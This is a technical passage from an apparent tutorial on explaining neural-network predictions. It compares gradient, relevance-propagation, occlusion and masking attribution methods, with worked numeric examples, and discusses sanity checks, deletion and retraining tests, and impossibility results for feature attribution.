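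Averaging the gradients in step 3 causes a separate problem. Suppose a channel has the activations [[1, 0], [0, 1]], and the network uses only its top-left cell, so that the gradients are [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. The average gradient is 0.5, and the Grad-CAM map is [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]]. The bottom-right cell is as bright as the top-left one, although the logit doesn't depend on it. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) therefore multiply each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels, which gives [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. They prove that for networks with a single fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer, this map shows exactly what each cell adds to the logit. For networks with several such layers, neither method has a guarantee.

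On chest scans, Grad-CAM suggested that a network had based lung findings on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. With everyday photographs, however, people tended to prefer Grad-CAM's less faithful maps. Draelos and Carin showed 250 pairs of maps to crowd workers, who for most kinds of object judged the Grad-CAM map larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Choosing between the two methods by eye, or by overlap with the object, would therefore favor the less faithful one.

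### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Some methods go all the way back to the pixels but change the rules for getting there. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, built a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to show which pattern in an image had caused a particular activation in a hidden layer. It keeps that activation, sets the rest of the layer to zero, and repeats three operations until it reaches the pixels:

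- Unpooling reverses max pooling, a step that shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The forward pass records where each maximum was, and the deconvnet puts the value back there.
- Rectification sets negative values to zero.
- Filtering applies the layer's own weights in the opposite direction.

The reconstruction resembles a fragment of the photograph. In one case, nine image patches that strongly activated the same channel had little in common, and the reconstructions showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background.

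Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had trained a network without max pooling, so there were no recorded positions to use, and the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable images from its higher layers. They proposed guided backpropagation instead. The ordinary gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation differ mainly in what they do at a neuron's max(0, ·) step. The gradient lets a signal through if the neuron was active in the forward pass. The deconvnet lets it through if the signal itself is positive, and guided backpropagation requires both:

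| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before max(0, ·) in the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal arriving from the layer above | −4 | 5 | 6 |
| Passed on by the gradient | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Passed on by the deconvnet | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Passed on by guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Guided backpropagation produces sharp pictures, often with clear eyes, ears and stripes. But it drops the −4, and with it the information that neuron 1 counts against the target. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the two altered rules computes a true gradient. Draelos and Carin cite work by Nie and colleagues showing that both methods partly reconstruct the input image, which would explain the sharpness without reference to the network's decision.

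Guided backpropagation maps also differ little from one class to another. Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs containing two kinds of object and asked crowd workers which one a map depicted. The workers were right 44 per cent of the time with guided backpropagation and 61 per cent with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. The coarse Grad-CAM map selects the region, but the fine detail still comes from guided backpropagation. Randomising the network's weights barely changes that detail, so a crisp stripe or whisker in the map isn't evidence of what the network used.

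### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the logit as an amount to share out. The chosen logit starts with all the relevance. Each neuron then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum, and the process repeats layer by layer until the relevance reaches the pixels or tokens. For inputs with activations aᵢ and weights wᵢ feeding a neuron with relevance R, the basic rule is

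Rᵢ = aᵢwᵢ / (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …) × R

Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives activations (1, 2) through weights (3, −1). The inputs contribute 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × −1 = −2, which sum to 1. The first input therefore gets a relevance of 3/1 × 1 = 3 and the second gets −2/1 × 1 = −2. These scores add up to 1, so the total relevance is unchanged. The second score is negative because that input lowered the neuron's activation. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of the scores it gets from each.

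The division becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight is −1.49, the contributions are 3 and −2.98 and their sum is 0.02. The same relevance of 1 then gives scores of 150 and −149. These still add up to 1, but they would be far larger than the other scores in the map, and a tiny change in either activation could double them or reverse their signs. If the sum is exactly zero, the rule is undefined. The usual remedy is a stabiliser, a small number ε that moves the denominator away from zero. With ε = 0.1, the denominator becomes 0.12 and the scores fall to 25 and about −24.8. They add up to only 0.17, so the stabiliser absorbs most of the relevance. In the first example, where the denominator was 1, it absorbs only about 9 per cent.

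The basic rule is closely related to gradient methods. According to Draelos and Carin, LRP with a stabiliser is equivalent to gradient times input with a modified gradient, which uses the ratio of output to input at each nonlinear step. For the function max(0, x), this ratio is the same as the ordinary gradient: 1 when x is positive and 0 when it is negative. In a network made of such neurons, the basic rule therefore gives nearly the same map as gradient times input, including the blank map under saturation. Users of LRP often choose other rules for some layers. One shares relevance among positive contributions only, which in the first example would give 1 to the first input and 0 to the second. This avoids cancellation but leaves out evidence against the output.

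Transformers need further rules, because much of what they compute is not a weighted sum with fixed weights. An attention head multiplies its attention weights by values, and it computes both from the input. Holding the attention weights constant would be simple, but then no relevance could reach the tokens that determined where the head attended. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adds a rule for each of three operations:

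- When attention weights multiply values, each factor gets half the relevance. If a weight of 0.7 multiplies a value of 2 and the product has relevance 1.4, then 0.7 goes to the weight and 0.7 to the value.
- At the softmax that produces the attention weights, AttnLRP uses a first-order approximation around the current scores. Sharing in proportion would not work well here, since a score of zero still produces a positive attention weight.
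- At normalisation, which rescales a position's list of numbers, it treats the scaling factor as a constant, so relevance passes through unchanged.

The equal split is a convention, since nothing in the network determines that each factor accounts for half of a product. A different split would give a different map. The method is attractive in practice because it takes little compute. Like a plain gradient map, it needs only one forward and one backward pass to give every token a signed score.

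### Covering one patch at a time

Occlusion covers part of an image and measures how the network's output changes, so it needs no rule for passing scores backward. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball".

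Two other pictures show why this is worth the extra computation. In both, a display of the strongest activations would have highlighted the wrong part. Lettering on a car caused the strongest activation in the last convolutional layer, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. In a photograph of a dog with people, the strongest channel responded to the human faces, but the output depended on the dog.

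The number of forward passes depends on the patch and the step between positions. For a 224 by 224 image and a square patch, it is

((224 − patch width) / step + 1)²

A 32-pixel patch with a step of 8 needs 25 × 25 = 625 passes. A 16-pixel patch needs 196 passes without overlap, 2,809 with a step of 4, and 43,681 with a step of 1. A smaller step gives a smoother map, but the patch size still limits the detail. A patch that is too small may have no effect because the network can recognise the object from what is left, while a large one may cover two objects at once.

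As with saturation, covering one patch at a time misses duplicated evidence. If either a cat's ears or its whiskers alone would be enough for the label "cat", both look unimportant.

### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many parts of the image at once, in random combinations. For each mask they record the class probability, and a pixel's score is the average probability over the masks that leave it visible:

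score of a pixel = average of f(masked image), given that the pixel is visible

Suppose the output is 1 if the ears or the whiskers are visible and 0 otherwise, and each mask hides the ears and the whiskers independently with probability one half. The ears and the whiskers both score 1, because the output is 1 whenever either is visible. RISE thus finds evidence that covering one patch at a time would miss. A patch of sofa with no influence scores 0.75, the average output over all masks. Zero therefore has no special meaning on a RISE map, and a display scaled from the lowest score to the highest will show some region as important even if the scores hardly differ.

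Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a small grid. They keep or drop each cell at random, then enlarge the grid with smooth transitions and shift it by a random distance. For a 224 by 224 image, each cell of an 8 by 8 grid becomes 28 pixels wide. They don't mask pixels independently because the image's 50,176 pixels have far too many combinations to sample, and because scattered changes to single pixels can alter a network's output for reasons unrelated to the picture's content.

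*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used 4,000 masks on such a grid, which means 4,000 forward passes per image, and the scores are still estimates. If each mask shows half the image, every pixel is visible in about 2,000 masks. If the output typically varies by 0.3 from mask to mask, the average over those 2,000 masks is uncertain by about 0.007. Repeating the procedure with new random masks shows which details are stable.

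RISE can explain a mistake without access to the network's internals. One classifier gave the label "cow" to a photograph of sheep, and RISE's map for that label highlighted the only black sheep. *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision* rates RISE as the most faithful of the methods it compares. Part of that advantage may come from the deletion and insertion tests, which hide and reveal pixels much as RISE does.

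### Learned masks

A third form of occlusion searches for the best mask. According to Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, Fong and colleagues first looked for the smallest smooth mask that made the class score collapse. They later fixed the area in advance and looked for the mask of that size with the greatest effect. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, build on the second version. Each pixel gets a mask value M between 0 and 1, and the network sees a mixture:

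M × original image + (1 − M) × blurred or black image

The search adjusts the mask M to raise the class probability and penalizes visible areas that differ from a chosen share of the picture, such as 5 per cent. The method then compares masks of several sizes and selects the smallest one that keeps the probability above a threshold. The result is easy to state because it identifies a part of the photograph, such as a particular tenth, that is enough for the label.

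Byra and Skibbe ran 4,000 training steps per image, each requiring at least one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. This kind of search uses the classifier's gradients, although surveys often list learned masks among the methods for closed models. Different random starts sometimes led to masks that did not overlap. This isn't necessarily an error, because an image can contain several regions that are each sufficient for the classification, such as the ears and the whiskers. Byra and Skibbe therefore also searched for a second mask outside the first, and found that a network could associate a label with both the object and its usual surroundings. Someone who computes only one mask may miss the other explanations.

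### Inputs unlike the training data

All three forms of occlusion produce images unlike any in the network's training data. Photographs rarely contain a uniform grey square with sharp edges, so training gives no indication of how the network will respond to one. The score may fall because the square hid the cat's face or because the square itself resembles something else. Petsiuk and colleagues give an example of the second case, where an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may lead a classifier to report a balloon.

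Each way of filling an occluded region has a drawback. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later version with random pixel values, which removes the uniform surface but adds texture. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) explains that multiplying by zero after preprocessing also amounts to filling the region with a constant image. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training photographs, the fill is that average colour, not black. A constant patch can make a region look too important because it adds sharp edges. Blurring avoids those edges, but Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings. The region can then look unimportant.

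The most principled way to fill an occluded region is with a set of plausible replacements, which shows how the output would change if the region contained something else that fits the scene. Zintgraf and colleagues did this by sampling new pixels conditional on the neighbouring ones. Abhishek and Kamath report that an explanation for the classifier VGG-16 took 70 minutes on average, even on a graphics processor. For everyday use, it is more practical to repeat the map with grey, blurred and noisy patches and trust only the regions that matter with all of them. Integrated gradients has the same difficulty, since its baseline must also define what a missing input looks like.

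### Removing words and sentences

When a language model is available only through a company's interface, a user can still remove a word or sentence from the prompt and compare the answers. If the interface returns the probability of a given text, each removal needs one call, and the removed part's score is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer. If the interface returns only text, the user must decide what counts as a change, such as the answer naming a different drug. Testing each sentence of a 40-sentence prompt then takes 41 answers, including one for the full prompt. Because models often vary their wording at random, ten answers per version, or 410 in total, would be safer.

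Shortened prompts can also be unlike ordinary text. Deleting a word often breaks the grammar, and deleting "not" reverses the meaning. Deleting whole sentences is safer, but the sentence that follows may begin with an "it" that no longer refers to anything. If the prompt contains the same fact twice, removing only one copy will have no effect, just as with the ears and whiskers.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) consider methods that remove parts of the input too expensive for generated text, and warn that masked prompts can differ from what a model normally receives. They train a second network on a model's prompts and answers to score how well prompt sentences and answer sentences belong together. A third, smaller network learns from these scores to pick out the prompt sentences that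 matter for a chosen part of an answer. After training, explaining an answer requires no further calls to the original model.

This saves money when there are many answers to explain, but the scores then describe a substitute model that has learned which sentences tend to go together. Rezaee and colleagues call the method observational, not causal. A prompt sentence can fit an answer well even if the real model would have written the same answer without it. Removing the few top-ranked sentences and calling the real model again would test, at little cost, whether the answer depends on them.

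LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, also rely only on the model's inputs and outputs. LIME hides random combinations of image segments or words and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting outputs. Akhtar (2023) notes in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* that LIME's results are unstable. SHAP estimates the Shapley value of each part of the input, the game-theory average described earlier.

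### Comparing the methods

The costs below are for one map of a 224 by 224 image, except in the last row.

| Method | Access | Cost | Resolution | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Late activations and final weights; often retraining | One forward pass | Late grid, often 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 | Works only with one kind of final layer |
| Grad-CAM | Late activations and gradients | One forward and part of a backward pass | Same | Hides negative evidence; can mark cells the network did not use |
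| Guided backpropagation | All layers | One forward and one backward pass | Single pixels | Redraws the image; little difference between classes |
| LRP and AttnLRP | All layers, with a rule for each operation | One forward and one backward pass | Single pixels or tokens | Very large scores from small denominators; result depends on the rules |
| Sliding patch | Outputs only | 196 to 43,681 forward passes in the examples above | Patch size | Misses duplicated evidence; unnatural input |
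| RISE | Outputs only | About 4,000 forward passes | Smooth regions about 28 pixels wide | Sampling noise; unnatural input |
| Learned mask | Outputs and gradients | About 4,000 forward and backward passes | Smooth region of a chosen size | Shows one of several sufficient regions; unnatural input |
| Sentence removal | Text interface | One call per sentence, or several if answers vary | Sentence | Misses repeated facts; broken context |

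For a convolutional classifier with open weights, Grad-CAM or HiResCAM is a sensible start, and covering the marked region with two different fillings is a quick way to check the result. LRP is worth setting up when a user needs signed scores for many tokens and can't run hundreds of passes per answer. Sliding patches suit closed models and questions about removal, such as whether the model would give the same diagnosis without the hospital's stamp on the scan. RISE is worth its thousands of passes when the evidence is likely to be duplicated, and a learned mask is worth the passes it needs when the user wants to know how little of the image is enough.

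## Checking that a saliency map depends on the model

Every method described so far produces a map for any network, including one that has learned nothing. A user should therefore first check that the map changes when the network changes. This check needs no new training, whereas some of the later tests require thousands of extra passes or training a new network.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, carried out the weight randomisation mentioned earlier in four steps:

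1. Compute the map of a chosen logit for a set of images.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the maps again for the same logit.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until every weight is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They used Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, which they randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. One of their measures was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Another was SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look.

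Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random.

The result for gradient times input and integrated gradients depended on how one compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A four-pixel example shows how both can be true:

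| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Product | 0 | 0.2 | −1 | 2 |
| Gradient, random network | −2 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Product | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −2 |

Without their signs, both products rank the pixels in the same order, so the correlation is 1. With the signs it is −0.8, but such chance values average out to about zero over thousands of pixels. The map's shape comes from the input and its signs from the network, so showing only absolute values hides most of the network's contribution.

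Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed considerably. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and a viewer could easily have taken them for a valid explanation. Because this test needs a full training run, it suits people who develop saliency methods better than people who use them.

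Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that conclusions about images did not transfer directly to text, although multiplying by the input carried the input's structure into the map, as it had with images. Anyone explaining a language model therefore has to repeat the test on that model.

### Why guided backpropagation fails

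Part of the reason is the design of convolutional networks. In a network that slides one small random filter over the image, applies max(0, ·) and sums the results, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neurons around that pixel are active. In a uniform area the same neurons are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of active neurons changes, so the gradient does too. Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency methods applied to such a network behave like edge detectors, which find outlines without any training.

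Guided backpropagation strengthens this effect by discarding negative signals at every layer. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Nie and colleagues (2018) also found through mathematical analysis that, under certain conditions, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet do not depend on the particular weights, especially when the weights are random.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf extended the explanation in 2020 to a larger family of methods with altered backward rules, including several forms of LRP. If a rule passes on only positive shares, repeated sharing evens out the differences between starting points. Suppose that at each layer, each of two neurons keeps 0.6 of its score and gives 0.4 to the other. Starting from "cat", the scores go from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48) and (0.504, 0.496). Starting from "dog", they go from (0, 1) to (0.496, 0.504). After three layers, the scores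 barely depend on which class the user asked about or what the layers near the output had learned. More recently, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that its method SplitLRP gave almost the same maps (a rank correlation of about 1.00) after randomisation of the last three layers of the classifier VGG16, and attributes this to weight matrices without negative values.

### Objections to the randomisation test

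Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even an untrained network responds mainly to the digit, and a correct map of the trained network would mark the same pixels. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The guided backpropagation map of the trained network marked the espresso, while the map of the untrained network marked both pictures.

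This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But the evidence consists of example images, and it doesn't help someone whose photographs each show one centred object, because the maps of trained and untrained networks still look alike for such photographs. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass on their tasks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) supports this conclusion. It got both gradient times input and LRP to pass by comparing the gradients of all the logits and setting some pixels to zero.

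The choice of similarity measure can also decide the result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that SSIM rewards noise. Leaving out small constants, the part of SSIM that compares patterns is

2 × covariance of the two maps / (variance of map A + variance of map B)

Two unrelated noise patterns have zero covariance, so their SSIM is close to zero, which is the best possible result on this test. A method that drew random dots would therefore pass easily. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they perform well.

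Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely, because a partly random network still behaves somewhat like the original. Suppose one activation is five times as large as another and both feed a neuron with random weights. If the larger one's contribution is positive, the smaller one's exceeds it only about 6 per cent of the time, so regions that strongly activate the intact lower layers will usually still dominate the output. In ResNet-34, which has connections that copy activations past each block of layers, randomising a single layer left the new logits strongly correlated with the old ones. An accurate map should then stay much the same. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

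Smooth maps cause the opposite problem to noisy ones. Two maps with the values (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have exactly reversed orders, but their cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the maps as vectors, is 0.99. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports this problem in a medical image classifier that produces its own explanation. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity was still 0.963, but the rank correlation was negative and the overlap of the top 10 per cent of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The method would therefore fail the check by cosine similarity but pass it by the other two measures.

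Hedström and colleagues proposed two revised versions of the test in 2024. One averages the maps over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random, instead of measuring the similarity between maps. It relies on the idea that a map of learned behaviour should have more order than a map of random behaviour.

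Results from real networks are often intermediate. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) randomised a network that steers a car, and the rank correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.44 partway through and ended at 0.56. The paper attributes the remaining correlation to the layout of the input. For two other outputs, the randomised maps were nearly constant, so a rank correlation couldn't be calculated. *Playing the network backward* (2026) counts such cases as zero similarity, which gives them the best possible score. Reporting them separately is better, since a blank map doesn't show that the original was accurate.

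A user can run the test on a few dozen images of the kind that need explaining, keep the signs of the map's values, and report both a rank correlation and the overlap of the top pixels. The output of an edge detector on the same images is a useful comparison. If the trained network's map resembles the edge detector's output as closely as it resembles the random network's map, the user should choose another method.

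### Deletion and insertion

A map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. The deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues made popular, checks whether the marked pixels matter to the output. It removes pixels from most to least important and records the class probability after each step. If the map is right, the probability should fall quickly.

Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a complete photograph, and then 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the removal of 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the pixels. The usual summary is the area under this curve. With equal steps, one takes half of the first and last values and all the values in between, and divides by the number of steps:

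(0.9/2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1/2) / 4 = 0.30

Removing pixels in random order might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

(0.9/2 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1/2) / 4 = 0.55

The lower area means that the output depended more on the pixels highlighted by the map than on randomly chosen ones. The figure of 0.30 would be hard to interpret without the second calculation, because a network that loses confidence after any damage to the image will give a low area for every map.

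The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the area is 0.70. The two tests can disagree. If either a cat's ears or its whiskers are enough for the label, a map that marks only the ears does well on insertion, because adding the ears restores the score at once, but badly on deletion, because the remaining whiskers keep the score high.

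In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) respond to this problem by removing the least important inputs first. The output should then stay stable for as long as possible. A map that leaves out the whiskers isn't unfairly penalized, because the ears are among the last inputs removed.

Deletion has the same weakness as the occlusion methods: it tests the network on images unlike those it was trained on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists three choices that affect the result: how large the removed pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the curve tracks the predicted class or the correct one. The last choice matters only when the prediction is wrong, which is often when people most want an explanation. In those cases, deleting the evidence for the wrong label can raise the probability of the right one.

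Deletion tests can also contradict the randomisation test. Using 1,000 photographs and three classifiers, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions that each method scored highest. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation or by several forms of LRP lowered the class score substantially more than blurring those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation therefore did well at finding regions the output depends on, even though it had failed the test of whether its maps depend on training.

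Binder and colleagues treat this as evidence against using randomisation to rank methods. It might also mean that guided backpropagation finds the prominent object in any photograph, and that blurring that object usually lowers the score. These interpretations could both be true, but running the deletion test on an edge detector's output as well would help to separate them, because an edge detector finds prominent objects without access to the network.

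Some applied researchers now report both kinds of test. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs and tested whether its predictions depended on the hand or on the classroom behind it. They combined Grad-CAM maps with deletion, insertion and weight randomisation, and concluded that the predictions depend on the signing hand. Deletion and insertion are more relevant to that conclusion, since randomisation shows only that the maps depend on training.

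### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues (2019) tested whether a drop in accuracy after deletion came from lost information or from the strange appearance of the damaged images. Their method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image and trains a new network on the altered training images. The new network has been trained on images with gaps, so if its accuracy is still low, the removed pixels must have held information needed to classify the images.

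Suppose a model's accuracy is 80 per cent, and falls to 70 per cent after a random half of the pixels is removed and the model is retrained. If removing the half that a saliency method ranked highest gives 60 per cent, the method found useful pixels. If it gives 72 per cent, the method did worse than chance. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the main result of Hooker and colleagues was that several attribution methods performed close to random rankings. However, *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its learned masks passed both ROAR and weight randomisation.

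There are good reasons not to take a poor ROAR result as proof that a map is wrong:

- The gaps can give away the answer. If a method marks a cat precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise the hole. The more accurate the map, the clearer the shape. Schwenke and Atzmueller cite work that demonstrated this on images, and found in their own earlier experiments that masks could carry class information in less obvious ways too.
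- The new network can use other evidence. If the original relied on ears and the new one learns to use whiskers, accuracy stays high even though the map of the original was correct. ROAR measures which pixels the task requires, and a user usually wants to know which pixels a particular network used.

A later test, ROAD, deals with the first problem by filling the gaps with values that fit their surroundings, which also makes retraining less necessary. With ROAR, comparing three methods and a random ranking at five levels of removal, with three repetitions each, takes 60 training runs. For explaining a single finished model, deletion with two or three different fillings is more informative and needs no training.

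### Stability

Kindermans and colleagues examined what happens to a saliency map when the input changes in a way that makes no difference to the network. For example, a neuron with weights (2, 1) and input (1, 3) outputs 5, and gradient times input gives (2, 3). Adding 1 to every pixel value and subtracting 3 from the neuron's constant to compensate changes the input to (2, 4) and leaves the output at 5, but gradient times input becomes (4, 4). The second pixel no longer scores higher than the first, although the computation is effectively unchanged.

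Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives (4, 4). If the baseline moves with the data, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the method gives (2, 3) again. This kind of instability shows that the method depends on a reference point that was chosen but not stated. Defining the baseline in terms of the data ("a black image" instead of "zero") removes the instability.

Imperceptible changes to an image can also change its saliency map, partly through the gradient fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages out. This matters most when someone has a reason to mislead an auditor. To test for accidental instability, a user can add slight random noise to the input several times and check that the top-ranked regions stay in place. A map that changes may still be faithful, since the gradient may really vary that much between nearby inputs, but it describes such a small neighbourhood of the input that it's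 of little use as an explanation.

### Disagreement between methods

Another difficulty is that different methods often rank the inputs differently for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. Sarpong and Commey report that, in a comparison of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5.

Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, and occlusion describes the effect of removing something. These effects differ under saturation, so two maps can disagree and both be correct. Agreement can also mislead. Adebayo and colleagues note that LRP with a stabiliser, integrated gradients and some related methods all approximate the product of input and gradient, so three similar maps from this family are closer to one piece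 of evidence than to three. Agreement between a gradient method and an occlusion method is stronger evidence because the two work so differently.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when inputs carry the same information, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete across networks. For example, a medical data set might record each patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds. One network could learn to use the first column and another the second, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking puts kilograms first for one network and pounds first for the other. A stable ranking is the same for both networks, and a complete one puts one column above the other, so a ranking that is both stable and complete is unfaithful to one of the networks.

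The preprint's remedy is to average the attributions over many networks. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of networks, so averaging over 25 reduces the typical error to a fifth. Both columns then get about the same score, and the ranking no longer places one above the other. Averaging is sensible for learning about the data but less helpful for checking one deployed network, which may well use only one of the columns.

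### An impossibility theorem

Even a stable map that passes every test so far may not support the conclusions that people draw from it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied two common uses of such maps. One is algorithmic recourse, where, for example, someone turned down for a loan might want to know whether a higher income would have helped. The other is finding spurious features, where a doctor might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Both questions are about what the model would do if one input were different.

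The theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness, the axiom that fixes the total of the attributions, and a form of linearity. This linearity property means that if a model is a sum of functions that each use one input, an input's attribution depends only on the function that uses it. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

In such a sum, an input's attribution must equal the change in its own function between the baseline and the actual value. This leaves out everything the function does in between and beyond. Take two loan models whose score for income is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the applicant's income of 50,000:

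- In model A, the score rises steadily to 1 and keeps rising.
- In model B, it rises to 1.2 at 45,000, falls to 1 at 50,000 and keeps falling.

Income gets an attribution of 1 in both models, so nobody can tell from the attribution that a higher income would help the applicant in model A but hurt them in model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every question about how a model responds to an input near its current value. The theorem puts this in terms of a rule that looks only at the attribution and decides between two possible behaviours:

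specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of being right on any model with one behaviour, and specificity is its lowest chance on any model with the other. If a rule is right at least 80 per cent of the time on every model where more income helps, it is right at most 20 per cent of the time on some models where more income hurts, so by these measures it does no better than tossing a weighted coin.

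The theorem needs two further conditions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the question is about, as a black image nearly always does. The models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple bends further away, as ordinary neural networks are.

It does not apply to the plain gradient, which lacks completeness. For small enough changes to an input, the gradient always shows whether the effect is noticeable. A complete method can get this wrong even for tiny changes because its scores also depend on the model's behavior near the baseline. Completeness is one of the main arguments for integrated gradients, but it is a disadvantage for judging the effect of small changes.

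Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is not limited to the theorem's worst case. They show that, for the functions axⁿ − x with a random a, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time under certain conditions. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested attributions on 20 examples per network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

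The image result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the test covered individual pixels, ten at a time, and few people use a map to learn the effect of one pixel. The theorem also applies to groups of inputs, so complete methods have no guarantee for whole regions either, but it doesn't establish how often they fail on regions in practice. Deletion tests on the network being explained are better evidence of that.

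The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of integrated gradients, which satisfies completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For the loan, this means changing the income and reading the new score. For the watermark, it means altering the watermark's pixels in many ways and checking whether the output ever changes.

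They also calculate how many runs this takes. For one input, assuming a limit L on how fast the output can change, the chance of detecting an effect with n random trials is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

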